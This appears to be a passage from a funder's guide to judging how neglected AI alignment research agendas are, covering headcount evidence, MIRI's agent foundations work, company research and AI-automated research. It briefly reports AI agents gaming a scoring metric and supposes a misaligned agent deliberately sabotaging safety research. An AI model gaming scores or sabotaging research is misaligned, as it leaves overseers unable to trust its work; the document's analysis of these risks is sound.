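A problem may also be neglected because it is premature, as experiments on collusion between AI agents were before there were capable agents to test. Several people may have tried it, failed and moved on without writing anything down. Or the work may not lead to publications or job offers. This last reason is the most encouraging for a funder, because it has nothing to do with how much good the research would do.

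### How little the headcount changes

An invented example shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose an assessor starts by giving a 20% chance that a problem is overlooked, meaning that it is important and more researchers would make good progress on it, a 40% chance that it is important but hard, and a 40% chance that it is unimportant. The assessor then learns that few people work on the problem and that two serious attempts at it failed.

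| Description | Starting probability | Chance of few workers | Probability after the headcount | Chance of two abandoned attempts | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked | 20% | 0.9 | 23% | 0.1 | 7% |
| Important but hard | 40% | 0.7 | 36% | 0.6 | 67% |
| Unimportant | 40% | 0.8 | 41% | 0.2 | 26% |

To update on the headcount, the assessor multiplies each description's starting probability by the chance of few workers under that description, which gives 0.18, 0.28 and 0.32. Dividing each by their total, 0.78, gives the new probabilities. The probability of "overlooked" rises only from 20% to 23%, because a small number of workers was likely under all three descriptions. Even if every overlooked problem had few workers, that probability would rise only to 25%.

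The abandoned attempts matter much more, because they are six times as likely if the problem is hard as if it is overlooked. But this depends on why the teams stopped. If both stopped because their funder closed, which could happen to a team working on any problem, the three chances would be about equal and "overlooked" would stay at 23%. The attempts also need to be independent. If the second team gave up mainly because the first one had, the two attempts are closer to a single piece of evidence.

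A problem that is probably important but hard can still be worth funding, as nuclear fusion may be. Experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues rated some alignment topics this way. But the case for funding such a problem has to rest on its importance and some plausible way to make progress, because the number of people working on it adds almost nothing to the case.

### If everyone else is well informed

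There is also a general argument that headcounts predict little about marginal value. Suppose *r* researchers working on a problem do *a* × ln(*r*) good in total, where *a* reflects how important and tractable the problem is. The next researcher then adds about *a*/*r*, so returns diminish. Suppose *a* is 100 for one problem and 10 for another, and 110 researchers are divided between them. If the researchers know these values and all want to do the most good, they will switch problems until 100 work on the first and 10 on the second. At that point, the next person would add about 1 unit of good on either problem, so nobody can do more good by switching.

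The second problem has a tenth as many researchers, but a newcomer has no reason to prefer it. Someone who assumed the two problems were equally important and tractable would think the second was ten times better. In a field like this, the problems with no researchers would be the worst choices, because everyone had considered them and found a better problem to work on.

Researchers are only partly informed and partly agree about what matters, so the number of people working on a problem is still some evidence of whether it has been overlooked. But if two problems look equally good and one has far fewer people, the assessor should suspect that other researchers know a reason to avoid it. Donny Feng, in a critique of the neglectedness criterion, warns that an area with little funding may be hard to make progress on or have no projects that can grow. It is safer to look for problems that people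 avoid for reasons unrelated to the value of solving them.

One reason a tractable alignment problem may be overlooked is that many researchers aren't free to move to it. They depend on short grants and need visible results to get the next one. In the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay by the alignment theorist John Wentworth, a researcher wrote that almost all junior researchers have an incentive to grind out papers for longer than they should. That researcher had stopped doing so, and would have stopped sooner without short-term grants. Under these conditions, a problem that needs two years of reading before the first result will lose researchers, however valuable it is.

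The argument also assumes shared values. An AI company gains directly from research that makes its current model more useful, while most of the benefit from preventing a future catastrophe goes to people outside the company. This could help explain why so many people work on iterative alignment. Researchers also can't be well informed about which problems are hopeless if those who fail don't report their failures.

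An assessor can use these incentives to predict the headcount before looking it up. If a problem takes years to show results, produces little that conferences will publish and doesn't help sell products, few people will work on it even if it is valuable. A low headcount is then weaker evidence that informed people rejected the problem.

### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

Wentworth believes pressures like these have shaped the whole field. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he argues that most safety researchers work on what is easy and neglect the problems most likely to decide humanity's survival. He compares them to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

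His main explanation is a selection effect. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its sensors have been tampered with. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she is making no progress, and switches to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems and produces some small results. He feels he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up working on easy problems, whether or not they matter.

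Wentworth also thinks that people flinch from hard problems. If they can't see where to start within the first few seconds, they switch to an easier version and justify the switch later. He blames recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities, and believes that most people need roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc to see where to start.

He assumes that the field is looking in the wrong place and links to other essays for the evidence. He acknowledges that his account of selection would hold even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. It explains why few people work on hard problems, but it doesn't show that more people should. In the invented example, accepting his account might raise the chance that a hard problem has few workers from 0.7 to 0.95. After updating on the headcount, the probability of "important but hard" would then be 43% rather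 than 36%, and that of "overlooked" would be 20% rather than 23%.

Alice was also right to leave, since she was achieving nothing. Hiring ten more people like her wouldn't help, and Wentworth proposes recruiting different people instead. A funder who accepts his argument should look for researchers who already have a promising approach to a hard problem, not just for more people to work on it.

Many readers disagreed with him. One thought that much of what he criticised was a sensible preference for tractable problems. This reader added that theorists don't agree on what the hard parts are. Paul Christiano, for example, listed 27 disagreements with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. If most theorists are wrong about the hard parts, those who refuse to switch problems could spend years on something irrelevant. The reader guessed that this had historically done as much damage as chasing easy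 results.

Leo Gao compared alignment with the early days of language models. When GPT-2 could write a passable story about unicorns, nobody knew whether this was a step towards general intelligence or a curiosity, and he thought interpretability might be in the same position now. Wentworth largely agreed about interpretability and exempted it from his harshest criticism. He thought it could plausibly solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

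His claim about recruitment was weaker. A commenter with access to MATS's figures said that only about 20% of participants in its last four or so programmes had been undergraduates, and that about half of those accepted were working professionals. The evidence for the flinching is anecdotal. One reader remembered people saying openly, around 2019, that the real problems were too difficult and they needed to earn a living. Another had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years and thought that the vast majority did tractable, comfortable work.

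Wentworth and his critics mostly agree that researchers favour tractable problems. They disagree mainly about whether results on those problems will still be useful once somebody solves the rest of alignment. Wentworth thinks most won't be, while Gao thinks it is often impossible to know in advance.

### Five checks

An assessor can learn more about why a problem has few researchers from a handful of interviews than from a more precise headcount. Interviews can first establish who has tried the problem and how hard they tried. Published papers are a poor guide because people seldom write up failures. A reader of Wentworth's essay said that researchers in cognitive neuroscience wasted a lot of effort repeating studies whose results had never been reported. The assessor can ask researchers to name anyone who spent at least three months on the problem and stopped. If three capable people worked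 on it for a year without success, that is far better evidence of difficulty than if they had tried for an afternoon.

The assessor should then ask those people why they stopped. A proof that no solution of a certain kind can exist is strong evidence that the problem is intractable. It is weaker evidence if they couldn't see what to do next, and almost no evidence if their grant ended. One critic of Wentworth's example thought that people too often abandon an approach at the first apparent hurdle, even when nobody has shown that the approach can't work.

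Next, the assessor should find out whether researchers who understand the problem avoid it, and why. The assessor can ask them privately what they would work on if they had five years of guaranteed salary. If many would move to the problem, incentives are probably keeping them away. If they would stay where they are, they probably doubt that the problem is important or that they could solve it.

A small pilot can test tractability directly. Two people working for six months would cost about $220,000, based on the costs assumed earlier for theoretical work. The funder and the researchers should agree beforehand on what would count as progress, or they may reward any tangible output, as Bob's funders did. Suppose the chance of a successful pilot is 0.6 for an overlooked problem, 0.1 for a hard one and 0.3 for an unimportant one. In the invented example, a success would exactly cancel the effect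 of the two abandoned attempts, returning the probability of "overlooked" to 23%.

Finally, the assessor should check whether new tools have made the problem easier since the last serious attempt. A team that gave up in 2015 because its experiments needed too much computing power, or because a proof needed too many cases, might succeed today.

### Agent foundations as a test

Few people work on agent foundations, and its reputation owes a lot to the history of MIRI. People often confuse it with another MIRI programme, which involved more engineering and looked for a new basis for building AI that didn't depend on the training methods behind today's models. According to MIRI, agent foundations became its main focus in 2013, and the other programme took over that role from 2017 to 2020. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares reported that this second programme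 had "largely failed". Work on agent foundations continued, and the same update named two examples of it as MIRI's most interesting public research that year.

Soares didn't know whether the second programme had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. Outsiders can't easily find out, because MIRI kept most of the research private. Its failure is therefore weaker evidence that foundational research is difficult than "largely failed" suggests.

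MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team in June 2024. In that month's newsletter, MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become more pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in time, because AI was advancing so fast. It still praised the team for attempting one of the most crucial problems humanity faces. A MIRI representative (2024) added in the comments that its leaders lacked enough hope in the research to keep supporting it, but personally considered its existence a net benefit.

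MIRI's stated reason was therefore mainly about speed. In a late 2023 poll that most of its researchers answered, the median estimate was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. A funder who expects it sooner has even more reason to doubt that the research can be done in time. A funder who expects governments to slow AI development, or MIRI's current campaign for a halt to succeed, has less. A commenter on the newsletter made the point about MIRI's campaign, asking why MIRI wouldn't sponsor the research that a pause would give people time to do.

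The two programmes shared an institution and its leaders, and only one of them was agent foundations, so counting them as independent failures, which would lower "overlooked" to 7% in the invented example, overstates the evidence. Suppose the assessor instead counts one attempt that ended because it was too slow, and gives that outcome a chance of 0.3 if the problem is overlooked, 0.7 if it is hard and 0.4 if it is unimportant. The probabilities of the three descriptions are then about 14%, 52% and 34%. "Important but hard" is still the most likely, but the evidence is much less one-sided.

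Defenders of agent foundations argue that MIRI's record reflects problems with MIRI more than with the subject. One researcher, whom MIRI had once supported, thought that any serious approach to alignment needs the broad goals of agent foundations, and credited MIRI with important progress but blamed it for poor organisation and for paying too little attention to earlier research. When MIRI gave up, many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed. If that is why people avoided the area afterwards, they were repeating one group's verdict, and an assessor shouldn't count their avoidance as additional evidence of intractability.

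The subject may also need more patience than funders usually have. Commenters on Wentworth's essay noted that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. But one of them acknowledged that if good work can look like failure for a decade, funders can't easily tell it from bad work. In the discussion of *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a reader made a strong case for investing in early work to clarify basic concepts. The reader also accepted that if such work hadn't seemed useful to Kwa, he had reason to prefer concrete problems.

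Critics of agent foundations mainly complain that the theory has too little contact with real AI systems. One called it a castle in the clouds, because some of it assumes unlimited computing power or a clean boundary between an agent and the world. A defender replied that machine-learning theorists make the same assumptions, and that agent foundations researchers were the ones trying to do without the boundary. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair, who runs fellowships in the area, compares the field with computer science. He argues that once people had a good definition of computation, they could make progress on important questions without constantly checking the definition against the world. The comparison is encouraging only if somebody finds an equally good definition of an agent.

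Some researchers stayed in the field but had trouble getting paid. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been unemployed for over a month and had set up a page for public donations. A network founded for several former MIRI researchers applied to SFF and received relatively little. This looks like neglect for reasons other than difficulty, since experienced people were willing to do the work. The evidence is weaker if funders gave little because they had examined the research and shared MIRI's doubts, so an assessor should ask them for their reasons.

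The work has continued all the same. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations*, an index of posts up to September 2026, includes posts about conferences at Carnegie Mellon University, several fellowships and three papers on predicting sequences that Vanessa Kosoy announced in 2026. In July 2026, AIXI Labs announced that it would study a mathematical model of the most capable possible AI and use it to develop safety measures. Researchers can evidently make progress on the mathematics, but it is harder to tell whether this brings them closer to aligning a real system.

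A pilot could help show whether a problem is overlooked or intractable. One candidate is natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to learn the same concepts. One commenter cited experimental evidence that different AI models represent data in similar ways. Another replied that what matters is whether advanced models rely on such concepts so heavily that people could find a model's goal and change it. A funder could pay theorists to predict where a concept will appear inside a model and what will happen if somebody alters it, then pay an interpretability team to check the predictions.

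New tools may matter more here than in most areas, because AI has become much better at research mathematics. One supporter of the MIRI team wanted to keep the research alive in case AI could speed it up. In *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion that began in March 2026, a researcher found AI models good at recalling known results and writing code but "almost always useless" for new theory. The researcher's colleague, David Lorell, later found newer models better at the tasks they could already do, and was still testing them on theory. By October, AI had helped substantially in developing the mathematics in *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a post about how people can fail to cooperate with their future selves.

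How much AI helps with a problem depends on what is holding the subject back. Proving theorems now takes far less work, but much of agent foundations consists of working out which definitions to use and which theorems are worth proving. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a challenge in which entrants had a week to get their AI models to solve ten research-level questions. An assessor could copy this format, with five questions that need a proof and five that need a useful definition, and ask researchers to judge the answers. If the models did well on the proofs and badly on the definitions, a funder should look for the few people who are good at choosing definitions and pay for AI to do more of the other work.

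## Forecasting who will take the problem up anyway

A team that starts a three-year project in 2027 will share its problem with everyone who works on it until 2030, including people who haven't started yet. If 10 people work on an agenda today, one more looks like a 10% increase in effort. But if an average of 40 people would work on it during those three years anyway, the increase is only 2.5%. The right denominator is therefore the expected headcount during the project, not today's. When Andrew Critch scored AI research areas in 2020, he also forecast how neglected each would be in 2030.

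How far ahead a funder has to forecast depends on the problem. O'Brien and colleagues recommend funding multi-agent testbeds and independent tests of dangerous capabilities within two years, but suggest programmes of two to five years for securing AI infrastructure. A funder of the longer programmes has to guess who will have taken up the problem by 2031, which could include staff at AI companies, people new to the field, or AI systems that do research.

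### Companies with a commercial reason

If research helps a company sell its products, the company will probably pay for it without a grant. In *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams used this reasoning to predict which safety research Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would leave to others.

To find what the companies had published between January 2022 and July 2024, they went through the companies' websites by hand and searched arXiv for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They kept 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted it best. They then considered whether work in each category would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

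| Approach | Papers | Expected change in company effort |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | No large fall |
| Robustness | 10 | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | No large fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | Some increase |
| Unlearning | 2 | Some increase |
| AI control | 0 | Some increase |
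| Safety by design, including agent foundations | 2 | Little change |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave so that researchers can study them) | 1 | Little change |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Little change |

Two of the three expected gaps involve this reference's running examples. If several companies' systems interact and cause harm, it may be unclear whom to blame, so no single company has much reputation at stake and regulators have trouble writing a rule. Agent foundations is a long-term bet, unlikely to improve the next product. Companies have stronger commercial reasons to work on interpretability, because it attracts technical staff, may help them comply with rules on explaining AI decisions, and could show engineers how to build better models.

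The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety is too low. DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and had released Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between agents. The search missed the paper on the second version because its title contained none of the safety terms, and other relevant papers were left out because their first authors were from outside the company. The count also excluded unpublished work, so Delaney, Guest and Williams also looked at incentives.

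Anthropic wrote at least 12 of the 19 interpretability papers, and may have done so more because of its values and history than because of commercial pressure. If so, a forecast for interpretability depends heavily on one company's plans.

Even where companies have a reason to do research on a problem, they may not do the part that a funder cares about. Work on human feedback, for example, includes well-understood training methods, which companies already use, and debate between AI systems, which is still speculative. Delaney, Guest and Williams expected companies to concentrate on the well-understood methods. They also warned that companies may prefer safety tests that are easy to pass, so independent tests would be valuable however much companies spend on their own. An assessor should therefore forecast company effort for the specific agenda and count only work that would meet the need.

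Someone else may still take up a problem that companies neglect. For example, ARIA has already committed £59 million to developing AI systems with formal safety guarantees, one kind of "safety by design".

### What the companies did in 2025 and 2026

Delaney, Guest and Williams's forecast for model organisms was too pessimistic. They expected the risk of bad publicity to put companies off in general, though they allowed that Anthropic might continue such work against its apparent interests. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged teams of researchers to find it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published studies of how training that rewards one kind of bad behaviour can make a model misbehave more broadly.

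The forecast for multi-agent safety has held up better. Google DeepMind left most of this work out of its 2025 safety plan and helped pay outsiders to do it, roughly as one would expect from a company that takes the problem seriously but has little commercial reason to solve it alone. The plan includes monitoring and access limits for a model that turns out to be misaligned, which also fits the predicted interest in control.

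These examples show which topics the companies took up, but not how much effort they put in. To measure that, an assessor would have to repeat the 2024 search on later papers, preferably with terms that would find Melting Pot.

### Growth of the field

The table projects how an agenda with 10 people would grow at several rates. The rates of 21%, 30% and 45% are the earlier estimates for technical safety as a whole. Above roughly 100 people, 80,000 Hours is more confident that returns diminish.

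| Annual growth | Staff after three years | Average over the three years | Years until it has 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | Never |
| 21% | 18 | 13 | 12 |
| 30% | 22 | 15 | 9 |
| 45% | 30 | 18 | 6 |
| 100% | 80 | 34 | 3 |

The average is the right figure for a three-year grant, because the funded team works alongside few people at first and more later. At any of the three estimated rates, the agenda stays small for at least six years. Even if it doubles every year, its score on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale falls by only about 1 point over the grant. If every agenda grows at the same rate, their ranking stays the same, so a funder choosing between them only needs to know which will grow faster than the rest.

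Fitted rates won't show who will take up a small agenda anyway, so it is better to list other funders' unspent grants, advertised posts, and students who will soon finish. For multi-agent safety, for example, the list would include the $10 million programme from Schmidt Sciences and its partners. The assessor should leave out anyone the proposed grant would attract, since they wouldn't work on the problem without it.

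### AI systems as researchers

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude, its AI model, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models, and people still supervised the work it covers.

The share of work that Claude leads is a poor measure of how much Claude adds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, when Claude probably still led very little of the work. The median respondent estimated that a model called Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

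An outside estimate is lower. The AI evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the main result: Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Readers can't easily choose within that range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

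All of these figures describe Anthropic's research in general, so they don't measure how much AI adds to any alignment agenda. They also affect headcounts less than one might expect, because a newcomer with the same tools as everyone else still adds the same proportion. If AI makes each of 10 researchers four times as productive, they do the work of 40, and an 11th does the work of four, which is still a 10% increase. But AI companies often have stronger models than they have released, so a newcomer outside the companies might be only twice as productive as someone without AI. That person would add 5% to the work of 10 company researchers who are each four times as productive.

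Autonomous AI agents have a larger effect, because a company can add them without hiring anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The strong model scored 0% if it did no better than its weak teacher and 100% if it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Two researchers spent a week on the problem and reached 23%. Nine copies of Claude then worked on it for a total of 800 hours and reached 97%, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour by Anthropic's count.

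An assessor could use this to estimate roughly how much researcher time the agents' work is worth. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days for all seven days, they spent 112 hours on the first 23 points, or about 0.2 points an hour. The agents gained the other 74 points at about 0.09 points an hour, so an agent-hour is worth a little under half a researcher-hour. Agents doing the work of one full-time researcher would then cost about $100,000 a year, less than half the $220,000 assumed earlier for a theorist. The later points were probably harder to gain, which would make the agents worth more than this estimate, but the ratio could be completely different for another problem.

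### The problems that automated research may reach last

The agents in that experiment could test an idea, get a score and try again. Anthropic concludes that automated research is already practical on problems where a computer can grade the outcome, and that the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from coming up with and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. An agenda with a reliable measure could therefore gain the equivalent of dozens of researchers in a week, if somebody pays for the agents.

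Some interpretability research has such a measure. A researcher can plant a hidden goal in a model and check whether an automated method finds it. In multi-agent safety, researchers can count how often agents collude in a simulation, but the count doesn't show whether they would collude in a real market. In agent foundations, software can check a proof but not whether the theorem was worth proving. These differences suggest that automated effort will reach much of interpretability first and the conceptual parts of agent foundations last.

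The order may not last for the whole of a long grant. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and the suggestion from the best model of April 2026 in 64%. The result shows improvement on work that has no simple score, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company chose moments when people had gone wrong.

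### The case against relying on it

A funder who expects AI to take over a problem may decide not to pay people to work on it, which would be a serious mistake if the AI research turned out to be no good. The April experiment gives some reason to worry. Anthropic acknowledges that its result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and The Decoder, a news site, ran a headline saying the results had vanished in production. The agents also found unexpected ways to get a high score without solving the problem, even though people had designed the scoring.

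Flawed work by an AI agent would be harder to catch on a problem without a good measure. The agent might propose a definition of "goal" that looks convincing and fails only for systems much more capable than today's. A misaligned agent might even produce flawed safety research on purpose, and people would need to have already solved part of the alignment problem to trust its work.

Later results were more encouraging. By August 2026, automated researchers had developed ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. Their best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. This weakens the objection that the gains disappear on larger models, but researchers could already measure all ten kinds of failure. For problems that nobody can measure yet, the sceptics' case still largely holds, and an assessor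 should assume little useful help from AI for at least the first year or two of a grant.

### Restating neglectedness for the grant period

The assessor chooses a period, then estimates how much effort each source would add on average over that period if the funder did nothing. The growth estimate should leave out company researchers, who have their own row, so that they aren't counted twice. AI agents should be counted only if someone is likely to run them on this problem, and the assessor should estimate how many researchers their work is equivalent to. Since these forecasts are so uncertain, the assessor should make at least two. The example below uses an invented agenda with 10 people, none of them at companies, and a three-year grant.

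| Source of effort | If few others arrive | If many others arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Present researchers | 10 | 10 |
| AI companies | 0 | 12 |
| Growth outside the companies | 4 | 8 |
| AI agents, in researcher equivalents | 1 | 70 |
| Average effort over three years | 15 | 100 |
| Increase from one more person | 6.7% | 1% |

If the two forecasts are equally likely, the assessor should average the percentage increases that one more person would make under each, because neglectedness is that increase. The average is 3.8%, the same as if 26 people were certain to be working on the problem. Averaging the number of people instead gives 57.5 people and an increase of 1.7%, which understates how neglected the problem is. An agenda is therefore still fairly neglected if it is as likely to attract nobody else as to become crowded.

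On 80,000 Hours' scale, the forecast lowers this agenda's score from 10 to 9.2. The assessor should make the same kind of forecast for every agenda in the comparison, and use the forecast effort to estimate tractability too. Doubling the effort on the 10-person agenda would then mean adding 26 people. The AI row needs revising most often, because Claude's share of Anthropic's research changed so much in six months, a sixth of a three-year grant.

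## Estimating what one more researcher or dollar would achieve

An assessor who has forecast how many people will work on a problem can easily calculate how large an increase one more person makes. To estimate how much good that person would do, the assessor also needs to know the shape of returns, meaning how total progress changes as people join. Depending on that shape, a twelfth researcher on one problem may achieve far more than a 123rd on another, or less.

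### Logarithmic returns

The usual assumption is that every doubling of effort achieves the same amount of progress, so going from 11 people to 22 achieves as much as going from 122 to 244. If *N* people already work on a problem, the next one adds about *a*/*N*, where *a* again combines importance and tractability. McAleese counts 122 FTE in interpretability and 11 in multi-agent safety. By these counts, one more person does about 11 times as much good in multi-agent safety as in interpretability, if *a* is the same for both.

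Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect this shape in a field with many separate problems. Suppose ten problems take 1 researcher-year each, ten take 10 each, and ten take 100 each, and the hard problems are worth no more than the easy ones. If researchers start with the easiest, the first group takes 10 researcher-years, the second 100 and the third 1,000. Each group takes ten times as much work as the one before it and brings the same benefit.

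The logarithmic approximation is less accurate when a field is nearly finished. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, researchers work on 100 equally valuable problems at once, each 5% harder than the one before. Under logarithmic returns, extra work should be half as productive after 2,000 units of effort as after 1,000. In the example it is still about 70% as productive, because researchers have solved 81 problems by then and can concentrate on the other 19. With 200 problems, productivity falls by close to half, as the approximation predicts. Few people would say that any alignment agenda has solved 81% of its problems, so this error is probably small.

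Other fields provide some evidence. In *Part 4* of a series on research priorities, Cotton-Barratt (2015) finds support for logarithmic returns in drug approvals, manufacturing experience and the history of research. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. If returns are logarithmic, a fall that large would be expected if total spending to date had grown a hundredfold. But the number of approvals doesn't measure benefit very well. Approvals per dollar rose a little after 2010, partly because companies developed more drugs for rare diseases, and each of those drugs helps fewer patients. The drug figures are therefore good evidence that returns diminish, but weaker evidence that they are logarithmic.

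The elevenfold advantage shrinks if other people choose their problems sensibly, because *a* then tends to be larger for problems that more people work on, as *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out. If *a* rises with the square root of the number of people, for example, the advantage is only about 3.3-fold.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Work on some problems brings no benefit until somebody solves them, and nobody knows even roughly how much work that will take. Cotton-Barratt treats the difficulty of such a problem, meaning the amount of work needed to solve it, as fixed but unknown. In this model, the difficulty is log-uniformly distributed within some limits, so it is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 100 and 1,000.

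Suppose the limits are 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. This range covers four factors of ten, so there is a 25% chance that the first 100 researcher-years solve the problem and a 50% chance that the first 1,000 do. If people have already spent *z* researcher-years without success, the difficulty must lie between *z* and the upper limit *y*. The chance that *w* more researcher-years solve the problem is then:

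ln((*z* + *w*)/*z*) ÷ ln(*y*/*z*)

The first logarithm measures the part of the remaining range that the new work covers, and the second measures the whole remaining range.

| Work so far without success | Factors of ten that remain | Chance that 10 more researcher-years solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 researcher-years | 3 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 researcher-years | 2 | 0.22% |
| 10,000 researcher-years | 1 | 0.043% |

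Ten more researcher-years are 6.4 times as likely to succeed after 100 researcher-years as after 1,000, although simple logarithmic returns would suggest about ten times. The ratio is lower mainly because 1,000 researcher-years without success rule out more possibilities. The remaining range spans two factors of ten instead of three, so the same proportional increase in work is 1.5 times as likely to succeed. Returns also diminish a little over the ten researcher-years, and more so when they add 10% to the total than when they add 1%. This reduces the ratio from 10 to 9.6, and dividing by 1.5 gives 6.4.

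The result depends on the problem being solvable within 100,000 researcher-years. If the assessor starts with a 50% probability that it isn't, a long failure also raises that probability. The chances of success fall to 0.59% and 0.07%, and their ratio rises to 8.2. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. The chance of success from the next unit of work is then proportional to 1/*z*, so the ratio is close to ten. An assessor without a good reason to set an upper limit should therefore not rely on the ratio of 6.4.

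The estimate also depends on which approaches earlier researchers tried. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* develops a model in which a failure can mean either that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard. A thousand researcher-years spent on one approach provide less evidence about the problem's difficulty than the same number divided among ten approaches.

To apply the formula to an agenda, assessors need its total effort to date, which they can estimate from current staff. Cotton-Barratt shows that if effort has grown at a constant yearly rate *f*, the total is the current year's effort divided by 1 − 1/(1 + *f*). At 30% growth, the total is about 4.3 times the current year's effort, or roughly 530 researcher-years for interpretability and 48 for multi-agent safety. If each were a single problem with the limits above, ten more researcher-years would have a 0.36% chance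 of solving the first and a 2.5% chance of solving the second, which would reduce multi-agent safety's elevenfold advantage to about sevenfold.

### What changes if others would do the work anyway

The 1.4% in the table is the chance that the next ten researcher-years solve the problem. A funder who pays for them makes less difference than that if other people would soon have done the same work. Cotton-Barratt therefore counts the benefit of getting the solution sooner. If 50 people are working on the problem when somebody solves it, one extra researcher-year brings the solution forward by a fiftieth of a year, or about a week. The extra work also frees the last researcher-year for something else, but he thinks counting this rarely changes the estimate by more than a factor of two.

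Alignment researchers may need a solution before developers build a dangerous system. Suppose they have done 100 researcher-years of work so far and will have done 1,000 by then. Ten more would bring the total to 1,010 and raise the chance of a solution in time by only 0.14 percentage points, a tenth of the figure in the table. For a problem with a deadline, the estimate therefore depends heavily on the forecast of how much work other people will do.

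Both calculations assume that nobody reacts to the extra work. In the medium term, a good result might attract more people to the problem, which would make the first grant more valuable. Later, other funders might see that the best opportunities are gone and spend their money elsewhere.

### Too few people to get started

Diminishing returns may not begin with the first researcher. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Saulius Šimčikas describes the difficulties of starting work on something new, such as the welfare of fish bred for bait. There is no knowledge to build on, every employee is a beginner, and potential donors have never heard of the problem. A charity that expands a well-known service, such as a suicide hotline, can hire people who already know how to run one.

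The invented agenda below needs set-up work of this kind. It makes little progress until six people work on it, which is enough to build shared test environments and supervise newcomers. After that, each doubling of the number of people adds 18 units of good a year.

| People | Good done per year | Gain per person since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | – |
| 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 12 | 23 | 3 |
| 24 | 41 | 1.5 |
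| 48 | 59 | 0.75 |

Suppose another agenda gains 1.2 units from each extra person. A third person on this agenda would add about 1 unit, so a funder who can pay for only one researcher should choose the other. But growing this agenda from 2 people to 12 would add 22 units, or 2.2 per person, which makes it the better choice for a funder who can pay for ten. Spreading those ten people equally over five agendas like this one would add only about 10 units. Two small funders could get the higher return by supporting the same agenda, perhaps by making each grant conditional on the other.

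One reply to Šimčikas was that tractability already accounts for set-up costs, since a small increase in resources solves very little of the problem. He agreed that the formula is true by definition, but found it confusing for new causes and preferred to think directly about what he could achieve. Another commenter suggested calculating the increase in resources from an investment of a particular size instead of from one extra dollar. This is more useful to a funder because it distinguishes between funding a single researcher and funding a team of ten.

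Set-up costs may also be lower than they look. A commenter thought that a new animal welfare cause could borrow skills from existing campaigns, though Šimčikas doubted that campaigns against companies would work on bait sellers. Multi-agent safety can also borrow from game theory and economics. Šimčikas called his point a minor argument against new causes, partly because early work shows whether a cause is promising. A pilot that produces nothing directly may still be worth funding if a funder would use the result to decide on a grant ten times as large.

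### Results that pay only when every part is finished

Critics of neglectedness object more broadly that some problems yield nearly all their value only once they are completely solved, as with developing a vaccine or possibly a method for aligning a very capable AI. They reason that solving such a problem requires doing the hard parts as well as the easy ones, so an hour of work at the start is worth as much as an hour at the end, and diminishing returns hardly matter.

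The critics' argument is right if everyone knows how much work the solution needs. If it takes exactly 500 researcher-years, the 50th and the 450th are equally necessary. But in the unknown-difficulty model, the expected value of further work falls as work accumulates, even though the model also assumes that work on a problem has no benefit until it is solved. Any year of work might finish the job, and an early year covers a larger proportion of the remaining possibilities. The argument therefore applies best to projects whose requirements are clear, such as building a known type of test environment.

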